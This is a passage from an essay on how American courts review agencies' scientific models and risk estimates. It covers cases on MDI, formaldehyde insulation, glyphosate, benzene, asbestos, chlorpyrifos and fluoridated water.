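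None of this shows that the Commission's model was unsound. Its own analysis of the Iowa storm found higher failure probabilities for several systems at once, so its staff knew about the problem. The Commission based the newer estimates on data from individual plants, discussed the uncertainties at length, and said that its assumptions tended to overstate the harm. The 1996 figures were intended as upper bounds, with the true value expected to fall below them 95% of the time. They are therefore a cautious benchmark, but part of the 120-fold gap comes from comparing these upper bounds with the plants' own estimates.

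The court had little reason to investigate the base estimate, because the groups did not dispute that the risk would have to rise more than 100-fold to call the finding into question. They argued that the Commission had left out some factors, which is a weak argument when the margin is large unless the challenger can estimate their effect. A later challenger would do better to question the model itself, or to pick a plant with a small margin and add up everything the Commission left out.

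## Whether the model fits and the gaps are admitted

A safety margin like the one in the reactor case is useful only if the model behind it suits the problem. A model combines data, such as emissions or tumor counts, with equations that turn the data into a prediction, such as cancers per million people. Challengers can attack the data, the equations, or the decision to use the model in a particular case. *Legal Aspects of the Regulatory Use of Environmental Modeling* (McGarity and Wagner, 2003) reviewed 30 years of such challenges to the EPA. Courts accepted that every model simplifies, and they usually ruled against challengers who argued only that a better model was possible or that their experts read the data differently.

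Challengers did better when they had evidence that a general model failed for a particular chemical, place or industry. The agency then had to show with its own evidence that the model still worked in that case. Some courts also second-guessed the policy assumptions that fill gaps in health risk assessments, though less predictably. In nearly all the cases the EPA lost, it had given a vague answer to a specific, well-documented criticism.

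### A solid that the model treated as a gas

Methylene diphenyl diisocyanate (MDI) is an ingredient of polyurethane foam. Congress listed it among 189 hazardous air pollutants and told the EPA to decide which of them posed a high risk even in small quantities. Companies that cut their emissions early could get six extra years to meet new standards, but the rules for high-risk pollutants were stricter. The EPA sorted most of the list in three steps:

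1. It imagined a typical factory that releases ten tons of gas a year, at 20°C, from a 10-meter stack. Its model put the concentration nearby at 5.02 micrograms per cubic meter of air, whatever the pollutant.
2. It looked up the concentration that a person could breathe for 70 years without harm. For MDI this was 0.05 micrograms, based on a study of rats.
3. It called a pollutant high-risk if the first figure was at least ten times the second. For MDI it was about 100 times.

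The manufacturers' trade association pointed out that MDI is a solid at 20°C, rarely evaporates, and usually enters the air as fine particles, which settle quickly. The EPA replied that factories probably released MDI at higher temperatures, so that it would spread like a gas, but offered no evidence. The agency had also dropped a planned "reality check", which would have limited the list to pollutants that at least one factory was known to emit more than ten tons of a year. The association had data showing that no factory emitted that much MDI.

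The EPA lost in the D.C. Circuit's *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1994). Judge Ginsburg accepted that the agency could model pollutants as gases in general without defending the model separately for every chemical, but he required some "rational relationship" between the model and the chemical. He added that the more rigidly an agency applies a model, the more closely a court will look when someone presents specific evidence that it fits badly.

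The association lost on a similar point. It argued that MDI escapes from many places around a factory rather than one stack, and the EPA admitted that its model generally overestimates concentrations in such cases. But the association had no specific evidence that MDI was unusual in this respect, so the court allowed the simplification.

The listing also failed because the EPA never checked whether the effect it relied on was serious. The agency had said it was looking for serious effects such as cancer, but the rat study behind the MDI figure had found only nasal irritation.

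The EPA had a better defense of its model that does not appear in the opinion. Because the predicted concentration was about 100 times the safe level and the cutoff was ten times that level, the model could have overstated the concentration tenfold without changing the result. But this defense required some estimate of how differently particles and gases spread, which the EPA had not made.

### Imperfect models that survived

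McGarity and Wagner describe several cases in which the EPA won with a clearly imperfect model. In *Huls America v. Browner*, the agency had listed a related chemical as extremely hazardous because of tests in which animals breathed it as a mist. The EPA conceded that people would be exposed this way only in a rare catastrophe, such as an explosion. The court upheld the listing because the agency had acknowledged the limitation and explained why it was planning for the worst case. In another case, judges accepted an air-pollution model with a large potential error after the EPA explained that the errors were generally large only over short periods and that its cautious assumptions made up for them.

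Courts can accept quite thin evidence that a model fits. The EPA tests how dangerous some industrial wastes are by simulating what would leak out of them in a town landfill. It lost in court when it applied this test to mining waste without showing that anyone might plausibly put mining waste in such a landfill. It later won on mining waste with eyewitness reports that some had ended up in town landfills, although the witnesses could not document what the waste was like. In the same case, it lost on waste from old gas plants. Industry had not produced that waste for over 40 years, and the EPA had no concrete evidence that anybody was sending it to landfills.

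Courts disagree more about whether an agency must test a model in the field. In *Ohio v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1986), the Sixth Circuit ruled that the EPA had acted arbitrarily when it relaxed sulfur dioxide limits for two power plants near Cleveland using a model it had not tested at either plant. The EPA had tested the model four times elsewhere, but both plants stood on the shore of Lake Erie, where the weather and terrain were unusual. McGarity and Wagner treat the case as an exception, and the court later said that agencies need not test every model at every site.

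The Ninth Circuit took the opposite approach in *Lands Council v. McNair* (2008). The Forest Service planned to thin a forest in northern Idaho and predicted that a small owl would survive there, based on the amount of suitable habitat. An earlier Ninth Circuit ruling had required the Service to check such predictions on the ground. An enlarged panel of judges overruled that requirement, writing that a court should not act as "a panel of scientists". The Service had to support its prediction with studies it reasonably considered reliable, but it could choose its own method unless the law prescribed one.

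The outcomes differed partly because the lake shore gave the Ohio judges a specific reason to doubt the model, whereas the Idaho challengers mostly wanted more confirmation. It is better to require field testing when there is a specific reason for doubt than to require it in every case, because a general duty would be impossible to meet for rare disasters.

### A cancer estimate from 240 rats

In 1982 the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned a foam insulation that builders pumped into walls, because the foam gave off formaldehyde. The Commission estimated the cancer risk with a computer model called Global 79, using formaldehyde measurements from 1,164 insulated homes and the results of a rat experiment. It estimated that living in such a home for nine years increased a person's risk of cancer by between zero and 51 in a million.

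In *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), the Fifth Circuit objected to relying on a single experiment, in which 240 rats breathed air with an average of 14.3 parts per million of formaldehyde and 103 of them developed nasal tumors. The judges wrote that the predicted risk would be "altered drastically" if 20 more or 20 fewer rats had developed tumors.

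They did not say by how much. In the simplest model, each unit of dose has the same chance of starting a tumor, and the risk at low doses is proportional to −ln(1 − p), where p is the share of rats with tumors. If 103 rats correspond to a human risk of 51 in a million, the other results would be:

| Rats with tumors | Share of 240 | Human risk per million |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | 35% | 39 |
| 103 | 43% | 51 |
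| 123 | 51% | 65 |

Global 79 was more complicated, so these figures are only illustrative, but a change of about a quarter is hardly drastic. It is also more than chance would usually cause. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, the number of rats with tumors would be within about 15 of the average in 95% of the repeats.

The extrapolation from rats to homes was a much bigger problem. The rats breathed air with about 180 times the 0.08 ppm of formaldehyde that the Commission found in an average insulated home. If risk rose in a straight line with dose, about 17% of rats should have developed tumors at 5.6 ppm, but the experiment found no statistically significant number of cancers at that dose. The estimate for homes therefore depended heavily on the shape of the dose-response curve at doses far below those in the experiment. The judges mentioned the lower doses only in a footnote.

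The sample of homes was also poor, because occupants had complained about the insulation in 827 of the 1,164 (71%). A Canadian study suggests how much this could matter. Formaldehyde levels averaged 0.054 ppm in insulated homes that people had inquired about, 0.040 ppm in randomly chosen insulated homes, and 0.034 ppm in homes without the foam. The foam therefore appeared to add 0.020 ppm in the first group but only 0.006 ppm in the second. The Commission objected that the study ignored the age of the foam, which strongly affects how much gas it gives off, but never explained why it relied so heavily on complaint homes or why it had not tested a random sample before banning the product.

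The manufacturers cited 11 studies, covering 10,000 workers in total, that found no significant increase in cancer. The court replied that such studies could hardly detect a risk of 51 in a million. At that rate, 10,000 people would be expected to have about half a case among them.

The court canceled the ban, writing, "To make precise estimates, precise data are required." McGarity and Wagner say the decision has been much criticized, but they note that the product-safety law required substantial evidence, which the Fifth Circuit considered a stricter test than arbitrary-and-capricious review. The court's criticism about the homes seems right. Its demand for precision is harder to defend, because the Commission had reported a range that started at zero. The court also rejected the Commission's finding that the foam irritated people's eyes and throats, mainly because the Commission had not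 estimated how often this would happen, so an agency could lose whether it gave a rough estimate or none.

The CPSC asked the Fifth Circuit to reconsider, citing significant errors of fact and law, but the court refused in June 1983. The International Agency for Research on Cancer has since classified formaldehyde as carcinogenic to humans. This classification supports the CPSC's warning that formaldehyde can cause cancer, but not its estimate of the risk in homes.

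### A default that outlived the evidence

When the EPA does not know how a carcinogen behaves at low doses, it usually assumes that the risk is proportional to the dose and that only a zero dose is completely safe. It therefore set a goal of zero for chloroform, which forms when chlorine disinfects drinking water. An expert panel convened by the EPA then concluded that chloroform did not follow this pattern and that low doses appeared harmless. The EPA kept the zero goal anyway, because abandoning the default would set a precedent and the agency wanted its Science Advisory Board to review the question first.

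In *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2000), the D.C. Circuit set the goal aside. The court said that further review might be desirable but gave the EPA "no reason for acting against its own science findings in the meantime." The drinking-water law requires the EPA to use the best available science.

In a case about the Great Lakes, by contrast, a court let the EPA use an outdated figure for mercury. New evidence had emerged shortly before the agency finished its guidance, which a court order required it to complete. The EPA mentioned the evidence in the guidance and later told states they could use the newer figure. McGarity and Wagner think *Chlorine Chemistry* may be an outlier, and the EPA's caution in that case was understandable, since a single panel can be wrong. But a default assumption stands in for missing evidence, so it loses much of its justification once the agency accepts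 evidence against it.

### An unknown risk labeled "not likely"

In 2020 the EPA made a different mistake with glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup. It concluded that glyphosate was "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans". Under the EPA's own 2005 guidelines, that label is only for cases in which the data are "robust for deciding that there is no basis for human hazard concern". The guidelines have other labels for suggestive evidence and for inadequate information.

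The EPA had written in the same paper that it could not determine from the available evidence whether glyphosate was linked to non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the white blood cells. In pooled studies, people exposed to glyphosate were 30% to 50% more likely to develop it. The agency thought that chance, bias or exposure to other pesticides might explain this. In the Ninth Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), Judge Friedland held that under these guidelines an agency cannot call cancer unlikely when it is unable to reach a conclusion about the risk. The same court had reasoned similarly in the horned-lizard case.

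The EPA had also departed from its guidelines in reading the animal studies. Under the guidelines, passing either of two statistical tests is enough to rule out chance. A pairwise test compares one treated group with the untreated animals, while a trend test checks whether tumors become more common as the dose rises. Suppose four groups of 50 rats receive no dose, a low dose, a medium dose and a high dose, and 0, 1, 2 and 4 rats develop tumors, respectively. A pairwise test of the high-dose group fails because chance alone would produce a difference this large about 6% of the time, above the usual 5% cutoff. The trend test uses all four groups and passes, because chance would produce a trend this strong only about 2% of the time. The EPA discounted results that apparently passed the trend test because they had failed the pairwise one.

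The EPA also used tumor rates in untreated animals from earlier experiments, but only to dismiss tumors. A few extra cases mean little if a tumor is common in a strain of rat, but even a few are suspicious if it is very rare. The EPA's outside scientific panel had warned that using the rates only to dismiss tumors could introduce bias, and had identified cases in which the rates strengthened the evidence.

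The court canceled the health part of the EPA's decision because the agency's reasoning was inconsistent. It did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer, and the panel was divided on whether "not likely" was the right label. The EPA could have avoided the contradiction by choosing a different label, or perhaps by explaining why the human studies deserved so little weight that the animal studies settled the matter.

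The question is still open. The EPA expects to finish an updated assessment in early 2027 (Neeley, 2026, *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study*). In November 2026, researchers at the National Institutes of Health released three analyses that link glyphosate to cancer, according to *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group. The EPA's assessment matters more now that the Supreme Court has blocked thousands of lawsuits accusing Roundup's maker of failing to warn users about cancer (Whitehurst and Lieb, 2026, *Supreme Court ruling blocks thousands of lawsuits against maker of Roundup weedkiller*).

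### When outside experts disagree

When specialists disagree, an agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts, even if a judge finds the other side more persuasive. The Supreme Court stated this rule in *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), when it ruled unanimously for the Army Corps of Engineers, which was building a dam on a creek in Oregon. A memorandum by state biologists and a federal soil survey suggested that the dam would harm fish downstream more than the Corps had predicted, and opponents wanted the Corps to update its environmental impact statement. The Corps still had to examine the new information, and it had explained why it thought the information was less important than the opponents claimed.

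The Corps did worse in *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (2021), which concerned an oil pipeline under Lake Oahe, a reservoir on the Missouri River. The Corps had approved the crossing after finding no significant impact in an environmental assessment. The tribes and their technical consultants argued that the pipeline's monitoring system could miss leaks smaller than 1% of the flow, which would be up to 5,000 of the 500,000 barrels carried each day. They also said the Corps had underestimated the largest possible spill by assuming operators would notice a rupture and close the valves within minutes.

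The Corps had responded to these criticisms, but the D.C. Circuit required it to resolve them, found that it had not, and upheld an order for a full EIS. The ruling is compatible with *Marsh*, because an agency can hardly rely on its experts' opinion about a problem they have not addressed. But requiring an agency to resolve a dispute is stricter than requiring it to give a reasonable answer, since determined critics may never be satisfied. The requirement came from a federal NEPA regulation, no longer in force, that counted a "highly controversial" effect toward needing an EIS. After *Seven County*, a court would probably ask only whether the Corps had answered reasonably. The Corps could still fail that test if it did not address whether operators would notice a leak.

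Courts give particular weight to critics whom the agency consulted. McGarity and Wagner found that courts seem to expect a better explanation when an agency rejects the advice of a neutral expert body. This may discourage some agencies from seeking such advice on their models, since few are legally required to do so.

### Should judges use the courtroom test for experts?

In ordinary lawsuits, federal judges screen expert witnesses under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). They may ask whether anyone has tested the expert's method, how often it gives wrong answers, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether they generally accept it. If the judge finds the method unreliable, the jury doesn't hear the testimony. In *Regulatory Daubert*, Raul and Dwyer (2003) propose applying the same principles to the science behind agency rules.

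They argue that science used to govern the whole country should be at least as rigorous as science used to settle a private dispute. Like Elliott, they think agencies disguise policy choices as science, and they argue that public comment and peer review do not prevent this. Under their proposal, judges would examine an agency's methods but leave its policy choices alone. They openly intend it to make judges "less deferential, and thus more probing". By 2003, two courts had refused to apply *Daubert* to agency decisions and none had directly accepted the idea.

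One objection to applying *Daubert* to agencies is that it protects jurors, who may not recognize bad science, whereas an agency has scientists on its staff. Another is that agencies often have to act before anyone can run a decisive test. A cancer risk of one in 20,000 is hard to measure, so an assumption about low doses could fail *Daubert* even when it is the best available. If a judge excludes the evidence and the law puts the burden of proof on the agency, the product stays on the market, which favors whoever benefits from inaction.

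Fisher and colleagues raise a problem that applies to all close review of science. Lawyers for groups that dislike the rule choose which flaws to bring to court, and they can use nearly any flaw in a method to argue that the decision was arbitrary. A judge without scientific training might then undo years of careful work. *Gulf South* illustrates this danger, since a panel of 16 government scientists had found the rat study valid. McGarity and Wagner add that judges who demand too much scientific support penalize agencies for admitting uncertainty, and that the EPA has sometimes responded by concealing its models' weaknesses.

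Existing law already does much of what Raul and Dwyer want. The glyphosate judges examined the EPA's statistics closely without using *Daubert*, because the agency's own guidelines gave them a standard. The main gap is that an agency can write lenient guidelines, or none. In those cases, it would be useful to require the agency to answer the *Daubert* questions. An agency that relied on an untested model would have to say so and explain why it was still the best choice, but the judge would not exclude the model just because it was untested.

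## How much risk is too much in chemical cases, and who must prove it

The foam ban and the glyphosate label failed because of how agencies handled their evidence. But even a faultless estimate does not settle whether the risk is high enough to act on. Statutes set different thresholds, often with a vague word such as "endanger" or "unreasonable", and they differ in who bears the burden of proof.

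Suppose toxicologists estimate that a chemical gives one person in 100,000 cancer over a lifetime of exposure, but cannot rule out that the true figure is zero. The result depends heavily on which American law applies:

| Law | Threshold | Who must show what | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety | "Significant" risk | The government must show that the risk is significant | No new limit |
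| Color additives | Any cancer in people or animals | The maker must show safety, and one convincing animal study is fatal | Ban |
| Pesticides on food | "Reasonable certainty" of no harm | The EPA must be able to find the residue safe | Probably a ban |
| Toxic Substances Control Act, after a citizen petition | "Unreasonable" risk | The petitioners must show that such a risk is more likely than not | Uncertain |

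### Acting before the harm is proved

The D.C. Circuit interpreted "endanger" in *Ethyl*, the leaded-gasoline case in which Bazelon and Leventhal disagreed about how judges should handle science. The Clean Air Act let the EPA control a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare." In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to cut the lead in gasoline in stages, to an average of half a gram per gallon by 1979. Lead is a poison, but people also took it in from food, water and old paint, and no study could isolate the damage from car exhaust. The Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, argued that the EPA needed proof of actual harm.

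In January 1975 two of three D.C. Circuit judges struck down the EPA's rule to lower the lead content of gasoline. Courts were already divided over the burden of proof. In the same week, another appeals court upheld a strict workplace limit on vinyl chloride and in effect made the industry prove that it could not meet it, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline*.

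The full D.C. Circuit then reheard the lead case, *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), and upheld the rule by five votes to four. Judge Wright's opinion treats the statute as precautionary, so that regulation should come before the harm and, ideally, prevent it. On this reading, a hurricane endangers a town even if it turns away at the last moment. Wright wrote that agencies are "unequipped with crystal balls" and sometimes have to act with little or no evidence.

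Wright also held that the probability an agency must show depends on the size of the harm. A small chance of a grave harm can endanger the public as much as a large chance of a minor one. This resembles the expected-value measure that Sand proposes for standing, but Wright gave no formula or minimum threshold. A commentary in the Environmental Law Reporter complained that the opinion fitted the EPA's decision into ordinary judicial review only by playing down how unusual this kind of prediction was.

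The EPA's forecast held up well. Between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead in gasoline, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third.

### The repealed finding on greenhouse gases

Congress adopted Wright's approach in 1977, when it amended several parts of the Clean Air Act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health or welfare. The EPA relied on those words in its 2009 endangerment finding that six greenhouse gases were dangerous. The D.C. Circuit upheld the finding in 2012 without requiring the agency to say how much warming was too much.

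In February 2026 the EPA withdrew the finding and all its greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles. A draft of the withdrawal, published in August 2025, had argued, among other things, that the science was too uncertain. The draft relied on a report by five scientists whom the Department of Energy had engaged. A federal court later ruled that their group had broken the law on open meetings and balanced membership. The final version dropped the scientific argument, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026). The EPA now argues that the Act covers only pollution with local or regional effects, that new American vehicles emit too little to endanger anyone, and that regulating them is costly and futile.

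That change affects how closely judges will review the EPA's decision. Since *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves what a statute means, so the EPA gave up the deference it could have claimed for a scientific judgment. But the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program points out that if the courts agree that the Act doesn't cover these gases, a later administration could not restore the finding.

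The claim that the emissions are too small to matter is still partly scientific, but an agency could use it to dismiss almost every source of a global pollutant in turn, because each is a small part of the total. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument when it considered standing, and called American vehicles' contribution meaningful. The EPA can answer that standing requires only some contribution to the harm, while a finding of danger may require more.

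The D.C. Circuit had not ruled by November 19, 2026, according to *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026). Seventeen health and environmental groups filed the first challenge in February, and 24 states followed in March. Much of the early dispute has been over the record. The challengers say the EPA based its futility argument on modeling it did only after public comment closed, and they have asked the agency to reopen the matter. In July some of them asked the court for a 30-day pause so the EPA could answer before the main briefs were due, and the EPA opposed the pause in August, according to the docket in the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026).

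In September the EPA repealed most of its carbon limits for power plants and proposed to withdraw the endangerment finding for that sector too. Twenty-one children and young adults challenged the repeal on November 16 (Drugmand, 2026, *Youth Launch New Legal Challenge Against Trump's EPA*).

### One in a billion and one in a thousand

In a case about benzene, a solvent and gasoline ingredient that causes leukemia, the Supreme Court was much less willing to let an agency act on a suspicion. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had limited benzene in workplace air to 10 parts per million (ppm). In 1978 it cut the limit to 1 ppm. Its evidence of leukemia came mostly from workers exposed to far more than 10 ppm. OSHA didn't estimate how many people were dying from benzene exposure under the old limit. It assumed that no amount of a carcinogen is safe unless someone proves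 otherwise, and chose the lowest limit that industry could achieve.

In *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for industry against OSHA. The law review note *Safety Law—Occupational Safety and Health—The Benzene Case* recounts that Justice Stevens told the industry side at the hearing, "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result." Stevens wrote for a plurality of four that OSHA must first show that a significant risk is more likely than not, and only then ask what industry can afford. OSHA's record had no direct evidence of harm at the levels it wanted to forbid. Justice Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote on a different ground, that Congress had given the agency too much power without guidance.

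Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be a significant risk, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-1,000 chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapor significant. He added that the agency didn't need scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions.

The two figures differ by a factor of a million, but one is the risk from a single drink and the other is the risk from a habit. Someone who drinks eight glasses of water a day for 70 years has about 204,000 drinks. At one in a billion each, the lifetime risk is about one in 4,900, or about a fifth of the risk Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on. If all 227 million Americans in 1980 drank that much, about 660 of them would die each year. As in the methyl bromide case, a risk can look trivial or serious depending on the unit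 a judge uses.

Justice Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, said the "significant risk" requirement appeared nowhere in the statute. He argued that because the evidence did not allow a reliable estimate of the risk at low doses, requiring one put the burden of medical uncertainty on the workers Congress had meant to protect. He thought the Secretary of Labor should decide how to act when scientists cannot quantify the risk.

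The plurality had good reason to worry about an agency that could impose any affordable cost to remove a risk of unknown size, but its ruling did not show that the risk was small. OSHA then estimated the risk, and in 1987 it adopted the 1 ppm limit again. It calculated that exposure over a 45-year working life would cause about 95 extra leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers at 10 ppm and about 10 at 1 ppm. The 10 ppm limit, which the justices had restored, therefore carried about 95 times the risk in Stevens's one-in-1,000 example. The 1 ppm limit still carried about ten times the risk in his example, because OSHA also has to consider what is feasible.

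### The price of an asbestos ban

The Toxic Substances Control Act originally set a harder test. The EPA had to show that a chemical presented an "unreasonable risk", taking into account the costs of regulating it, and had to choose the "least burdensome" way of controlling it. In 1989, after ten years of work, the agency banned almost all products containing asbestos. It expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 if it discounted lives saved in the future, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

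The Fifth Circuit, which had thrown out the foam ban eight years earlier, threw out most of this one in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The EPA had compared a total ban with doing nothing, and had not worked out whether labels or partial limits would be enough. The judges also looked at the cost of each life saved, product by product:

| Product | Cost of ban | Lives saved | Cost per life |
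|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | $128–227 million | 3 | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | $23–34 million | 0.32 | $72–106 million |
| Coatings | $46–181 million | 3.33 | $14–54 million |
| Paper | $4–5 million | 0.60 | $7–8 million |

To show how few lives an asbestos ban would save, the judges noted that swallowed toothpicks would probably kill more people over 13 years than asbestos pipe, shingles and coatings combined.

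The EPA defended the expensive bans partly by citing benefits it had not quantified, including lives saved after the year 2000. The court said such benefits may decide a close case but cannot justify costs this far out of proportion. It saw no reason why the agency could not have estimated these benefits.

These criticisms are fair for pipe and shingles, but not for the whole ban. The four products in the table account for only about seven of the lives the ban would have saved and roughly half of its cost. By subtraction, banning the other products would have cost about $1 million to $3 million per life saved. Much of the benefit from banning those other products came from brakes. The judges were inclined to accept the cost of banning asbestos brakes, but the EPA had not properly examined whether cars with substitute brakes would crash more often. This gap mattered because extra crashes could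 have canceled out the lives saved.

The EPA did not complete another such ban before Congress rewrote the law in 2016. The agency must now decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost, and must take into account groups who are especially exposed or vulnerable. It must remove any unreasonable risk it finds. It can consider cost when choosing how to do so, but no longer has to choose the "least burdensome" option. Congress lowered the threshold for regulating but did not change how closely judges review the rule, so courts still ask whether substantial evidence supports it.

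In March 2024 the EPA used its new powers to ban chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. The rule gave some chlorine plants up to 12 years to stop using it. Challenges to the rule went to the Fifth Circuit. In June 2025 the EPA told the court that it would reconsider the ban, but a few weeks later it withdrew that plan and said it would defend the rule.

### A risk of one in 19 billion

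Congress can also stop an agency from deciding how much risk is acceptable. The Delaney Clause prohibits the FDA from approving a color additive that causes cancer in people or animals. In 1986 the agency nevertheless approved two cosmetic dyes that had caused cancer in laboratory animals. It estimated the lifetime cancer risk to people at no more than one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and one in nine million for Red No. 19, and argued that the law must allow an exception for trivial risks.

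In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit ruled against the FDA even though it accepted that the risks were trivial. It noted that eating one peanut every 250 days carries a much larger risk, about one in a million, if the peanut contains the permitted level of a natural mold toxin. Courts usually assume that Congress did not mean to regulate trivial matters, but the court found the text and history of this clause too rigid for that assumption.

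If all of the roughly 240 million Americans then alive had used Orange No. 17 all their lives, the expected number of cancers would have been about 0.013. For Red No. 19, it would have been about 27. The ban applied equally to both dyes, although Red No. 19 was about 2,000 times as risky.

An absolute rule takes little work to apply, and it protects the public if the FDA's figures are badly wrong. Those figures depended on the same uncertain step from animals to people that caused trouble in the foam case. But an absolute rule also prevents an agency from acting on good evidence that an animal result doesn't carry over to people. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3 in food because the dye causes cancer in male rats, though it explained that the mechanism does not occur in humans.

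### One pesticide in two courts

Congress exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause in 1996. The EPA may now permit a residue on food only if there is a "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from a person's total exposure, and it must normally add a tenfold safety margin for children. As with new drugs, doubt about a pesticide's safety weighs against approval.

Environmental groups asked the EPA in 2007 to ban chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that may harm children's brains before birth. The agency's scientists came to share much of that concern, and the EPA proposed a ban in 2015. Under new leadership in 2017, it refused the request, saying the science was unresolved. In 2019 it added that the groups had not supplied sufficiently reliable evidence of harm.

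The Ninth Circuit rejected that reasoning in *League of United Latin American Citizens v. Regan* (2021). The groups didn't have to prove that chlorpyrifos was dangerous. The EPA could keep the residue limits only if it found them safe, which it had not done. The court gave the agency 60 days to either revoke the limits or change them and find the new ones safe. Judge Bybee dissented, arguing that the majority had misread the statute and overstepped its role. The EPA revoked every limit that August.

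Farm groups then sued in the Eighth Circuit. In 2020, EPA staff had proposed continuing to allow chlorpyrifos on 11 crops, including sugar beets and soybeans, in certain regions. They found that restricting use in this way would keep total exposure at safe levels, even with the extra margin for children. In *Red River Valley Sugarbeet Growers Association v. Regan* (2023), the court restored the residue limits because the EPA had not properly considered this option before banning every use on food. The agency argued that it had to count all the uses that were legal at the time, and that the Ninth Circuit's deadline left it no other choice. The judges pointed out that the Ninth Circuit had expressly allowed the agency to change the limits.

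The two rulings are compatible, although one led to a ban and the other ended it. The Ninth Circuit decided what the EPA must do when it cannot find a set of uses safe, and the Eighth Circuit decided that the agency must also consider a smaller set that might be safe. But because the Eighth Circuit canceled the whole ban, farmers regained even the uses that the EPA had never found safe. In December 2024, the agency proposed revoking the limits again for everything except the 11 crops.

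### A judge decides about fluoride

In all these cases, judges reviewed an agency's decision, but in the fluoride case a judge decided the scientific question himself. Many American towns add fluoride to drinking water, at a recommended 0.7 milligrams per liter (mg/L), to prevent tooth decay. In 2016 the advocacy group Food & Water Watch and others petitioned the EPA to ban the practice, arguing that fluoride lowers children's intelligence. The EPA refused, and they sued.

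The Toxic Substances Control Act gives such petitioners an unusual right to de novo review in a federal trial court if the EPA refuses to start making a rule. They must show that an unreasonable risk is more likely than not. Judge Edward Chen, in San Francisco, rejected the EPA's request to limit the case to the studies in the petition.

Chen held a first trial in June 2020 but left the case undecided while the National Toxicology Program, a federal research body, finished reviewing the evidence. He held a second trial in early 2024, and the program published its review that August. The program concluded with "moderate confidence" that exposure to more than 1.5 mg/L was associated with lower IQ in children, but found too little evidence to say whether 0.7 mg/L had any effect.

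In September 2024 Chen found that fluoridation at 0.7 mg/L posed ["an unreasonable risk of reduced IQ in children"]. He followed the steps of an EPA risk assessment, which compares the level at which harm appears with the level to which people are exposed. The EPA usually wants the first to be at least ten times the second, because some people are more sensitive than others. Chen considered more than one starting point. Studies showed harm at about 4 mg/L in water. A pooled analysis of mothers and children in three countries linked a one-point loss of IQ to 0.28 mg/L of fluoride in a pregnant woman's urine. The margins work out as follows, with the toxicology program's figure added:

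| Measure | Level linked to harm (mg/L) | Exposure (mg/L) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, higher estimate | 4 | 0.7 | 5.7 |
| Water, toxicology program | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Urine, typical pregnant woman | 0.28 | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| Urine, highly exposed woman | 0.28 | 1.89 | 0.15 |

None of the margins reaches ten, and many women were already above the harmful level according to the urine measurements. Chen therefore did not have to decide exactly what that level was. He did not find it certain that fluoridated water harms anyone, and he let the EPA choose its response, which could have been as mild as a warning.

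The urine figures, which look the most alarming, reflect more than tap water, because people also take in fluoride from tea, food and toothpaste. In the Canadian study that supplied some of the pooled data, fluoride in pregnant women's urine averaged 0.69 mg/L in fluoridated towns and 0.40 mg/L elsewhere. The difference of 0.29 mg/L would correspond to a loss of about one IQ point. That estimate is probably high, because it relies on 0.28 mg/L, the cautious end of the pooled analysis's range, and the analysis's central estimate would imply a smaller loss. A one-point loss is too small to notice in a single child, though it could matter across millions.

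Chen's ruling depended heavily on the tenfold margin. The petitioners formally had the burden of proof, but they could meet it by showing harm at a higher level and too narrow a gap between that level and 0.7 mg/L, without showing harm at 0.7 mg/L itself. The remaining uncertainty then counted against fluoride. This is a reasonable way to protect sensitive people, and it is the EPA's own method. It fits less well when a substance also has benefits. The 2016 amendments exclude "nonrisk factors" as well as costs from this decision, so healthier teeth could not count in fluoride's favor.

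Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, the EPA might well have won. It could have pointed out that the best federal scientific review reached no conclusion about 0.7 mg/L, and a judge would have asked only whether the agency's caution was reasonable. Chen instead had to decide which side was more convincing. An advantage of a de novo trial is that witnesses face cross-examination and an agency cannot rely on its reputation, but it also leaves a national health question to one person without scientific training.

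The EPA appealed in January 2025 under the Biden administration, and the Trump administration continued the appeal on legal grounds, according to Bergeson, Engler and colleagues (2026) in *Appellate Court Vacates and Remands District Court Decision in TSCA Fluoride Case*. On May 21, 2026, three judges canceled Chen's ruling in a short unpublished decision. American courts are supposed to decide the case the parties present, and the Ninth Circuit (2026) held that Chen departed from this principle so drastically that he abused his discretion. It objected to his ["takeover"] of the evidence after the first trial. The petitioners had argued that experts in a long case must be able to use important new studies.

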